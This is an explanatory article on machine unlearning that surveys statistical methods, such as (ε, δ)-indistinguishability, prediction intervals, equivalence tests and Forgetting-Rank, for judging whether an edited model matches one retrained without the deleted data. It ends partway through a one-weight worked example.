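# Statistical tests for whether an edited model matches a counterfactually trained one

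## What it means for an edited model to match a retrained one

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the effect of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers who use such a method usually claim that the model is now as it would have been had it never seen the data. In 2023, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS posed a realistic scenario in which a model had learned to predict people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then asked for their data to be deleted. Entrants had to write a program that erased the effect of those photographs and kept the model accurate, in about a fifth of the time retraining would take. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that 1,121 teams took part, and describe judging the entries as a research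 problem in itself.

Privacy law created the first demand for claims of this kind. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on the data too, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still in dispute. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered one company in 2021 to delete models and algorithms derived from the data of users who had closed their accounts. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues) calls the case potentially a landmark. Developers of generative models now also use unlearning on copyrighted books and on text that could help someone build a weapon.

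Retraining without the data would settle the matter, but it is too expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov et al., 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Deletion requests also keep arriving after each retraining. Some developers could not retrain even if they had the money. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) notes that owners of deployed models often no longer have complete access to the original training data.

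The *original model* is trained on the full dataset, D. The *forget set*, F, is the part of D whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set*, D∖F, is the rest. A *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Developers produce an *edited model*, which most papers call the unlearned model, by starting from the original model and trying to match a retrained model with less computation than retraining takes.

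A retrained model may do well on the forget set F, since models generalise from the data they do see, so an edited model's errors on F are not enough to show whether it matches. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a training set of shapes from which someone removes two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because plenty of other circles remain, but gets the star wrong because few other stars do. An edited model that matches it has to do the same. The edit should therefore remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on F itself.

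Removing a whole concept is a different task. The forget set is then only a sample of the concept, so the edited model should be compared with one that never trained on any circle or star. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for this wider task and call the narrower one, removing only the forget set's influence, "untraining".

Researchers disagree about whether the retrained model should be the reference at all. Cooper and colleagues observe that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the retrained model might still draw something that resembles him. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that guarantees should cover what a model outputs and should drop the comparison with retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, take nearly the opposite view. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for claims that use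 the retrained model as the reference, and find other names for the rest. The disagreement is largely about which promise is worth making. A promise about outputs, such as that a model will never print someone's address, is different from the counterfactual claim that the model is as if it had never seen the address, and evidence for either one does little to support the other.

### Why the claim concerns distributions

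Training software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the data into small batches, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Training on the same data with a new seed gives a somewhat different model. So "the retrained model" is shorthand for a probability distribution over all the models that retraining could produce. Edited models form a distribution too, because the original model varies with its seed and the edit may add more randomness. Every test of a match is affected by how widely retrained models vary.

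A developer learns little by retraining once and measuring the distance between the edited and retrained models' weights. Two networks trained on the same data can end up with quite different weights, and Hayes and colleagues add that some rearrangements of a network's neurons change its weights a great deal without changing any prediction.

A small distance between the edited and retrained models can also be misleading. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear regression in which each training example affects only its own weight. If the model is trained without a given example, that example's weight is exactly zero. Suppose an edit shrinks the weight to 0.001. The edited model is now very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the non-zero weight knows the example was in the training data.

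Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) conclude in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that unlearning is a property of a procedure and cannot be determined from the finished weights. Each training step depends on the data only through an average over a batch, and different batches can give nearly the same average. They used such substitute batches to construct training records that avoid the forget set F and still arrive, within a small numerical error, at the original model. A developer could therefore leave the model unchanged, produce such a record, and claim that training without F could have led to its weights.

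This makes any definition inadequate if it requires only that retraining *could* have produced the model. A definition in terms of distributions compares how often each procedure produces models of a given kind, which is harder to fake by pointing to one possible training run. Under this definition, a single edited model can never fully settle the claim.

### (ε, δ)-indistinguishability

The usual measure of closeness comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much the result of a computation can reveal about one person's data. Write A for the training procedure and U for the editing procedure. Let T be any set of possible models, for instance all those that predict an age of 34 for a certain photograph. The edited and retrained models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every such T,

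Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ

and

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ T] + δ.

In words, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from an allowance of δ. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 1.105, so if 20% of retrained models predict 34 for the photograph, between 18.1% and 22.1% of edited models must do so. Raising δ to 0.01 widens the range to between 17.2% and 23.1%. It also allows an outcome that retraining never produces to occur in up to 1% of edits. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148, which rules out very little.

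Papers that use this formula differ in what they compare and how widely the bound must hold. Guo and colleagues, who call the property certified removal, compare the edited model with plain retraining and require the bound to hold for every dataset and every removed example. They describe δ as a cap on the probability that the stricter bound, with ε alone, fails. If training is differentially private, the developer can satisfy their definition by leaving the model unchanged, since no single example had much effect on it.

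Sekhari and colleagues instead compare editing after training on D with running the same editing procedure after training on D∖F, with an empty list of deletions. With this reference, the developer doesn't have to add noise during the original training. On its own, however, the test would also pass an editing procedure that discards the model and always returns the same fixed weights, with ε = δ = 0. They rule this out by separately requiring that the edited model still perform well on new data. To interpret a certified claim, a reader needs to know which reference it uses.

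The competition used a narrower version that is easier to test because it covers only one dataset and one forget set. Success on one forget set doesn't establish success on others, though a single failure is enough to refute a claim about all forget sets.

Unlearning is *exact* when ε = δ = 0, which retraining achieves trivially. Another method takes less compute. It splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only the models whose shards held the deleted examples. If the forget set is spread over all the shards, every model must be retrained and the method saves no compute.

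All other methods are *approximate*. Some come with a proof of their ε and δ, but most of these proofs require a convex loss, meaning roughly that the error surface has a single valley. Neural networks do not meet that condition, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) counts only a handful of recent methods with proofs that do not require it. The remaining methods are heuristics, such as further training that deliberately raises the model's error on the forget set. They have no such proof, so any claim that the edited model matches a retrained one depends on tests.

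### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest claim is that edited and retrained models have the same distribution of weights. A weaker claim is that they have the same distribution of outputs, even if their weights differ. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, call the first unlearning and the second weak unlearning, and describe them as white-box and black-box versions of the same idea. The weakest claim, and the easiest to check, is that the outputs match on the forget set only.

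Each claim implies the ones below it. If two procedures yield the same distribution of weights, they yield the same distribution of anything computed from those weights, including the model's outputs. This also holds for approximate matches, with the same ε and δ.

(ε, δ)-indistinguishability also answers part of Alkhatib and colleagues' case against retraining as a reference. They argue that closeness in weights does not guarantee similar behaviour, and give the model f(x) = a·b·x, where a tiny change in b changes the output greatly if a is large. This is a good objection to measuring distances between weights, but it does not apply to (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which bounds the probability of every set of models, including those that print a given secret. If retrained models print the secret with probability p, edited ones do so with probability at most e^ε·p + δ. This bound does not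 answer their other objection, because p itself may be too high.

The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. Suppose a language model's training data included one patient's medical file, and the forget set is that file. When asked about the patient by name, the original model gives the diagnosis, and a retrained model answers "I don't know." The developer edits the original model by adding a filter that returns "I don't know" to any question containing the patient's name. If every test question about the file uses the name, the edited and retrained models give identical answers, and the weakest claim holds.

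Suppose a user asks about the patient at a certain address who was admitted on a certain date. The filter does not block the question, and the edited model gives the diagnosis, which a retrained model could not do. The claim about outputs in general is therefore false, and so is the claim about weights, since the filter left them unchanged.

A model that refuses to answer may not meet even the weakest claim, because a retrained model may know something about the subject from other sources and give a partly correct answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that blanket refusal can score close to perfect on benchmarks that reward a lack of overlap with the true answer, while moving further from what a retrained model would say. Training the model to refuse, instead of adding a filter, changes the weights but can leave hidden knowledge that a little further training brings back.

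A match also depends on which version of the model is tested. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) distinguishes a guarantee that covers everything the developer stores from one that covers only what the developer publishes. Some of the paper's algorithms publish a model with random noise added and keep the version without noise for use in the next deletion. The stored model need not satisfy the definition even though the published one does, so testing the published model doesn't show whether the stored one matches a retrained model.

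### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, an assumption that the tester keeps unless there is strong evidence against it. For a claimed match, the usual null hypothesis is that the edited and retrained models come from the same distribution. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, often 0.05.

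Suppose a tester makes five edited models and five retrained ones and records each model's error on the forget set. If the two procedures do not differ, all 252 ways of dividing the ten values into two groups of five are equally likely. Only two of them put every value in one group above every value in the other. So if every edited model has a higher error than every retrained model, the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, and the tester rejects the hypothesis that the procedures match.

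A *false positive* is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means reporting a difference that does not exist. A *false negative* is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. The false positive and false negative rates are the probabilities of these errors. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size, which is one minus the false negative rate for that difference.

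With three models of each kind there are only 20 ways to divide the values, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. At a threshold of 0.05 this test can never reject, even if the "edit" did nothing to the original model. A high p-value therefore does not show that two distributions match, nor is it the probability that they do. The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the two distributions differ by more than a stated margin, so rejecting that hypothesis is evidence for a match.

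Papers on unlearning use different null hypotheses, so a false positive rate of 5% can mean different things in different papers. In the competition report, Triantafillou and colleagues look at one model at a time, and their null hypothesis is that the model was edited. A false positive therefore means mistaking an edited model for a retrained one. In the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that ε is no larger than some value, so a false positive means concluding that a method's ε exceeds that value when it does not.

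## How much retrained models differ from one another

A developer who retrains a model ten times on the same retain set gets ten different models. An edited model matches retraining if it is indistinguishable from another retrained model, so a tester first has to measure how much the ten differ from one another.

### Where the variation comes from

Training software draws the starting weights at random, reshuffles the data before each pass through them (an epoch), and often crops or flips images at random (data augmentation). The seed fixes all of these choices, but not the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) finishes the additions it runs in parallel. Because the GPU rounds as it adds, the total depends slightly on that order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in one test of cuDNN, Nvidia's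 library of neural-network routines. A developer can make cuDNN produce exactly the same result each time, but it then runs about 15% slower.

Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 image classifiers for each. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on which these networks reach about 90% accuracy. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points with new starting weights alone, 0.25 with a new shuffle of the training data, 0.23 with new augmentation and 0.22 with nondeterminism in cuDNN. Varying all four together gave 0.26. If the effects were independent, their variances would add, and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47.

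Retrained models differ because training is unstable and amplifies any small difference between runs. Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three epochs the altered and unaltered runs were ten points apart in accuracy, though both finished near 90%. When they repeated this with other weights, one-bit changes produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources of randomness combined. Fixing some sources therefore hardly narrows the spread as long as one remains. Linear models lack this instability. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained one repeatedly on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation below 0.01 points.

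It is less clear when in training the runs diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect weakens quickly when the perturbation comes later. Summers and Dinneen found nearly as much variation between runs even when they kept the runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs. The results may be compatible, because Summers and Dinneen let randomness vary between runs for all the remaining epochs, which disturbs training much more than a tiny perturbation does.

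### Stable totals, unstable predictions

Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. After 64 epochs, their average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. The best runs owed their higher scores to luck. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

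Each test image has its own probability that a newly trained network gets it wrong, and the errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Total accuracy therefore behaves like the result of tossing thousands of biased coins. If εᵢ is the proportion of networks that get image i wrong, the variance of the error rate on n images is

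(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. On an unlimited supply of new images, the standard deviation would be only about 0.033 points.

A retrained model is not trained on the forget set, so if that set is a random sample of the data, it is another test set for the model and the same reasoning applies. For problems with two classes, Jordan derives a simpler approximation, in which the variance is the average error rate divided by 2n. At an error rate of 15%, the standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points for a forget set of 2,000 examples and about 2.7 for one of 100. Small deletion requests are therefore hard to test by accuracy, no matter how stable the training is.

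Retrained models differ far more in their individual predictions than in their overall accuracy. Any two of Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on about 10.6% of the test images, although their accuracies were nearly the same. Suppose someone asks a company to delete a photograph, and 36% of models retrained without it would still classify it correctly. If the edited model also classifies it correctly, that is almost no evidence of whether the edited model matches a retrained one.

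Jordan also found cases in which the models themselves differ in quality. After only four epochs of training, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and nearly all of it would remain on an unlimited test set. The spread grows when the test data are unlike the training data. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches. Many real forget sets, such as all the records from one hospital, are also unlike the remaining data, so retrained models may differ more on them than ordinary test accuracy suggests.

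### Language models

Few groups can afford to train a language model many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds, but the models often chose different answers. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

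Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and lower accuracy. If a tester has only a handful of retrained models and one is an outlier, the measured spread grows, and an edited model that differs from every normal run may pass the test.

There are fewer measurements for larger models. *ReScraper* (2026) reports five runs of a 400-million-parameter model, with an average benchmark score of 0.154 and a standard deviation of 0.004. At three billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds. Averaging over many benchmarks hides larger differences on individual tests, and the same runs differ by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of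 a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed.

Three runs also give an imprecise estimate of the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to six times the estimate. With ten runs, it narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can be less stable than training from scratch. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs of the smaller version and 2.24 points across runs of the larger one, where some runs differed by more than 15 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly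 twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark, which is about ±3.4 points. The error bars in papers usually cover only sampling error, which comes from the choice of questions.

### Edited models vary too

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 original image classifiers for each dataset and edited each one ten times with different seeds. This let them split the variance of the result into a part that comes from the original model, σ²_train, and a part that comes from the edit, σ²_edit. If a tester trains I original models and edits each one J times, the variance of the average score is

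(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_edit / J).

Raising J shrinks only the second term. Many papers edit one original model several times and report the spread, which leaves out σ²_train entirely.

Leaving out the variation between original models can be a serious omission. The method SSD shrinks the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. Lanyon and colleagues' corrected version of it involves no randomness, so ten edits of one original model give ten identical results. Across different original models, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points. For another method, UNSIR, they estimate that a 95% confidence interval one point wide would require 736 original models on average, each edited three times. Retrained models typically varied less than edited ones.

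Edited models can also differ more from one another when the edit runs for more steps. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), four seeds of a small language model stayed close for the first few unlearning steps and then diverged.

### Testing one edited model

Often a tester has only one edited model, the one the developer wants to release. Suppose it scores x on the forget set, and K retrained models have an average score m and a standard deviation s. If the edited model comes from the same distribution as the retrained ones, x can differ from m for two reasons. A single model varies around the true average with some standard deviation σ, and the average of K models is itself off by about σ/√K. The variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/K), so the tester computes

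t = (x − m) / (s√(1 + 1/K)).

If the scores follow a bell curve, this value follows Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails to allow for the error in s. The same calculation gives a *prediction interval*, the range in which one more retrained model should fall:

m ± t* · s√(1 + 1/K).

For a 95% interval with K = 10, t* is 2.26.

In a hypothetical example, ten retrained models average 85.0% on the forget set with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and the edited model scores 86.4%. The standard error is 0.6 × √1.1, or 0.63, so t is 1.4/0.63, or about 2.2. The p-value is about 0.053, just short of significance at 0.05. The 95% prediction interval runs from 83.6% to 86.4%, and the edited model's score is just inside the upper end.

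A tester who used s/√K as the standard error would get t ≈ 7.4 and report very strong evidence of a difference. That calculation tests whether the edited model's score equals the *average* score of all retrained models. Most retrained models would fail the same test, because their scores also differ from that average.

Comparing the edited model with a single retrained one can mislead in the same way. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built MoME, a system that recognises people and vehicles across cameras. One part of the model, the Core, never trains on the forget set. They tested it with a membership inference attack, where a score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing. On one dataset, a Core model scored 0.569 and a retrained model 0.511, and the 90% interval for the difference excluded zero. But five retrained models ranged from 0.468 to 0.550,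 with a standard deviation of 0.032. Putting these figures into the formula gives t ≈ 1.9 on 4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.13.

A rank test does not assume that scores are normally distributed. If the edited model comes from the same distribution as K retrained ones, each of the K + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/(K + 1). With ten retrained models, it is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the edited model scores 100%. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 retrained models, or 39 for a two-sided test.

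Using more edited models reduces the number of full training runs needed, provided that each comes from a separate original model. With three edited and three retrained models, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is again 1/20, or 0.05, and reaching it takes six runs instead of 20. However, a test on all three edited models evaluates the editing procedure, and can miss a flaw that only the released model has.

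### Testing for equivalence

In the example, p = 0.053 doesn't show that the edited model matches. Evidence for a match requires an equivalence test, with a margin Δ set at the largest acceptable gap. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the gap is below +Δ, and the other tests whether it is above −Δ. Equivalence requires both tests to be significant at the 0.05 level, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

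The gap here is the difference between the average edited model and the average retrained one. With only one edited model, the tester must assume that edited models vary as much as retrained ones. In the example, the 90% interval is 1.4 ± 1.83 × 0.63, or about 0.25 to 2.55 points. This interval extends beyond a one-point margin, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. If edited models vary more than retrained ones, as Lanyon and colleagues often found, the interval is too narrow.

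More models allow clearer conclusions. The rows below are all hypothetical and assume a standard deviation of 0.6 and a one-point margin. With n edited models, the standard error becomes s√(1/n + 1/K).

| Edited models | Retrained models | Observed gap | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.053 | 0.25 to 2.55 | Neither |
| 20 | 20 | 1.4 | below 0.001 | 1.08 to 1.72 | Difference |
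| 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.22 to 0.42 | Equivalence |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.18 to 0.82 | Both |

The last row is not a contradiction. The gap is real, but smaller than the margin.

The test in the first row could not have established equivalence within a one-point margin, even if the edited model had scored exactly 85.0%, because its interval extends 1.15 points on either side of the observed gap. Adding retrained models narrows the interval only slightly. With one edited model and unlimited retrained models, it still extends 1.645σ on either side, or 0.99 points here. A developer who wants to show equivalence within a narrow margin needs several edited models, each made from a separate original model.

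Equivalence tests are still uncommon in unlearning research. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing which weights an edit may change. They measured how well a forgotten class could be recovered from the model's internal activity, with an equivalence margin of five points set in advance. On CIFAR-10 the three variants were equivalent, but all of them scored about 52 points above the retrained model. An equivalence result therefore supports a match with retraining only if the test compares edited models with retrained ones.

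The opposite mistake is to treat a failed equivalence test as proof of a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared edited language models with the original ones on retained text, found TOST p-values above 0.05, and concluded that "equivalence is therefore rejected". A high p-value only means that the test failed to establish equivalence. For one measure, the p-value was about 0.54, so the observed gap was almost exactly at the margin and the true gap could easily be on either side of it.

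### Who sets the margin

Statistics cannot determine how large a gap is acceptable. The developer benefits from a wide margin, while the person whose data are in the forget set may want a very narrow one. A regulator or an independent auditor is better placed to choose the margin, and should choose it before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the developer can pick the smallest margin that lets the edited model pass.

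The spread among retrained models is a useful starting point for deciding how large an accuracy gap to accept between an edited model and a retrained one. In the example, the difference in accuracy between two retrained models has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.6, or about 0.85 points. The person who asked for deletion could have received any of these models from full retraining, so it is hard to object to a gap well below 0.85 points on grounds of total accuracy.

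But a margin that grows with the spread is easier to meet when training is unstable. On Jordan's figures, the margin would be almost three times as wide for a developer who fine-tuned the larger BERT model as for a developer who fine-tuned the smaller one. A developer could also widen the spread on purpose, for instance by including retrained models with other batch sizes or fewer training steps. It is safer to use the spread to decide how many models to train, and to base the margin on the harm that a given gap could do.

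Another approach is to start from a claimed ε and δ. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, prove how far the average loss can move under (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. Let Φ be the expected loss of retrained models, on a scale from 0 to B. The expected loss of edited models is then at most

min{B, e^ε·Φ + δB, B − e^(−ε)·(B − Φ − δB)}

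and at least

max{0, e^(−ε)·(Φ − δB), B − e^ε·(B − Φ) − δB}.

In the example, the loss can be the error rate, so B = 1 and Φ = 0.15. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the average error of edited models must lie between 13.6% and 16.6%. A one-point margin corresponds to an ε of about 0.065. At ε = 1, the range is 5.5% to 40.8%, which is too wide to be a useful margin.

An average error outside the theorem's range refutes the claimed ε and δ, but one inside it doesn't establish them, because (ε, δ)-indistinguishability must hold for every other outcome as well. The theorem also sets a minimum ε for forcing a model to fail. Polat and colleagues calculate that raising the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 requires an ε of at least log 5, or about 1.6.

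### Why a shared seed does not give matched pairs

A tester might try to cancel the noise by pairing models that share a seed. For example, the tester could train an original model with seed 7 and edit it, retrain without the forget set using the same seed, and compare the two. If edited and retrained scores both have variance σ² and their correlation within pairs is r, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r). A correlation of 0.9 would cut the variance to a tenth of what it would be for independent models.

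Sharing a seed is unlikely to produce such a correlation once the data change. The seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but their effect depends on the data. Shuffling 50,000 examples and 49,500 examples with the same seed produces different orders, so the batches differ from the start. For language models, van der Wal and colleagues point out that their software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length training sequences, so a new shuffle also changes the sequences themselves. Removing a document shifts the boundaries between the sequences that follow it.

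The two runs may still share their starting weights, but Summers and Dinneen's experiment suggests that this reduces the variation only a little. Their one-bit runs shared the data order and almost every starting weight, yet varied nearly as much as runs that shared neither. Even retraining with the same seed and data may not reproduce a model. Lanyon and colleagues seeded Python, its numerical libraries and the data loader, but left some GPU operations nondeterministic.

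Paired runs may stay more closely matched when both start from the same pretrained model. Chen and colleagues repeated a run with the same seed after disabling the step that trains on the forget set, which shifted the random numbers available to the Core. The Core's weights changed by 1.3% of their overall size, while retrained models were about 13% away. This doesn't show that pairs stay matched when data is removed, because the Core's own training data was the same in both runs and the retrained models followed a different recipe. A tester can check by training several pairs and measuring r. If r is near zero, the tester should treat the two sets of models as independent.

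### Forgetting-Rank

A few retained examples may barely change a total score. If an edited model retains 10 of the 2,000 examples in the forget set, its accuracy on that set rises by at most half a percentage point. *Forgetting-Rank*, which Chen and colleagues introduced with MoME, compares models on each example separately, then averages the results.

The tester trains several shadow models by the same procedure as the model under test. For each example x in the forget set F, let S(x) be the shadow models that did not train on x. The tester computes the loss of every model on x and finds where the tested model ranks:

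r(x) = [½ + (number of shadows with a lower loss) + ½ · (number of shadows with an equal loss)] / (|S(x)| + 1).

Forgetting-Rank is the average of r(x) over F. With five shadows, r(x) is 1/12 if the tested model has the lowest loss of the six and 11/12 if it has the highest. If the tested model comes from the same distribution as the shadows, every rank is equally likely and the expected average is one half. A lower value suggests that the model retains information about the forget set, while a higher value means that it does worse on those examples than a model trained without them.

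To find out what the statistic can detect, Chen and colleagues deliberately trained models that violated a deletion request. The request covered 676 people in Market-1501, a dataset of pedestrian photographs, and these models were still trained on some of them. Five models that complied with the request scored between 0.491 and 0.514.

| People secretly kept | Forgetting-Rank | Kept people found by ranking individuals |
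|---|---|---|
| 14 (2%) | 0.510 | 13 of 14 |
| 34 (5%) | 0.479 | 31 of 34 |
| 68 (10%) | 0.482 | 59 of 68 |
| 169 (25%) | 0.465 | 158 of 169 |

The overall average detected violations of 5% or more. It missed the 2% violation, and even moved slightly in the wrong direction, because the other 98% of people diluted the signal. The last column shows the result of averaging the same ranks for each person, sorting people from lowest average rank to highest, and inspecting as many people as the model had kept. This finds almost everyone, including in the 2% case.

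The average was enough to detect these violations because the compliant shadows were unusually alike, with a standard deviation of 0.008. In the main Market-1501 experiment, which deleted half of the people, ordinary retrained models had a standard deviation of 0.085, so the shift of 0.035 from a 25% violation would be undetectable. With two other network designs, retrained models scored from 0.22 to 0.82, so the paper draws no privacy conclusion from the Core's score for those designs.

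Testing on many images doesn't make up for having few models. Photographs of one person tend to be easy or hard together, so their ranks are correlated. Chen and colleagues standardised each person's average rank so that the standard deviation would be 1 if the images were independent, but for retrained models it was 2.68. A test that treats every image as a separate observation would therefore find differences even between retrained models, and computing p-values over a language model's prompts carries a similar risk.

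If five models take turns as the tested model while the other four act as shadows, the five ranks for each example always average one half, even if every model has memorized the forget set. That average therefore tests nothing, and only a particular model's score, compared with the spread of the others' scores, is informative.

The choice of shadows creates a larger gap. The shadows come from the same procedure as the tested model, so if that procedure leaked the forget set into all of them, every loss would shift together and the ranks would not change. Ranking the Core against ordinary retrained models instead gave 0.083, the lowest possible value, on every seed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation, because the Core had a higher loss than the retrained models on the data both had trained on, and they would expect memorisation to produce a lower one. That is a reasonable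 argument that the Core does not remember deleted people, but its losses still do not match those of ordinary retrained models. A good Forgetting-Rank against shadows from the same procedure therefore cannot by itself show that a model is what plain retraining would have produced.

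## When training order leaves no single model to match

If only the seed varies, all retrained models come from the same training procedure. But developers train language models in stages, for example on web text, then on instructions, then on examples of safe behaviour, and using the same datasets in a different order can produce a different model. The result of retraining without the forget set may therefore depend on an order that an outsider does not know.

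In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (October 2025), Jiatong Yu, Yinghui He, Anirudh Goyal and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University argue that when a model has been trained in stages, matching a retrained model is an ill-posed target for edits that use only gradients on the forget set.

### Retrain equivalence and local unlearning

Yu and colleagues measure the distance between an edited model θ_u and a retrained model θ_r by their predictions on m test inputs:

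d(θ_u, θ_r) = (1/m) · Σ ‖Pred(θ_u, xᵢ) − Pred(θ_r, xᵢ)‖².

*Retrain equivalence* holds if d is at most a chosen tolerance τ. It compares the outputs of two individual models, not two distributions.

An edit is *local* if it needs only gradients on the forget set. A gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. The simplest local method, gradient ascent, takes repeated steps in that direction, so the model does worse and worse on the forget set. Local methods are popular for language models because the compute they need depends on the size of the forget set, not the whole training set. They are usually also *path-oblivious*, meaning that the developer applies the same procedure whatever the original training order.

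### Why the gap between two orders grows

The proof concerns linear regression on two datasets, A and B. Each training stage minimises the squared error on its dataset plus a penalty, μ‖θ − θ_prev‖², for moving away from the previous stage's weights. One model trains on A and then B, and the other trains on B and then A. If the data come from continuous distributions, the two models have different weights with probability one.

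Both models then go through gradient ascent on a forget set of k examples, with inputs X_U and labels y_U. With step size η, each step is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ(X_U θ_{t−1} − y_U).

The labels are the same for both models, so they cancel when one update is subtracted from the other. The difference in weights, Δθ, therefore follows

Δθ_t = (I + M_U)^t Δθ_0, where M_U = (2η/k) · X_UᵀX_U.

Any part of the difference that lies along the forget set's inputs grows by a constant factor or more at every step, and the rest stays as it was. After some number of steps t₀, the distance between the two models' predictions is at least

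(σ_U² · ‖P_UΔθ_0‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)^(2t).

Here P_UΔθ_0 is the part of the initial difference that grows, σ_U measures how strongly that part affects the model's outputs on the test inputs, and ρ is a positive growth rate. Once the distance between the two edited models exceeds 4τ, they cannot both be within τ of the same retrained model.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is also its prediction. Dataset A has one example, labeled 4, and dataset B has one example, labeled 8. With μ = 1, each training stage moves the weight halfway to the label. If the weight starts at 0, training on A moves it to 2, and then training on B moves it to 5. In the reverse order, training on B moves it to 4, and training on A leaves it there.

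The forget set is B. Retraining on A alone gives a weight of 2, whatever order the original model was trained in, so both edits have the same target. With η = 0.05, each step of gradient ascent increases the distance between the weight and the label 8 by 10%.

| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
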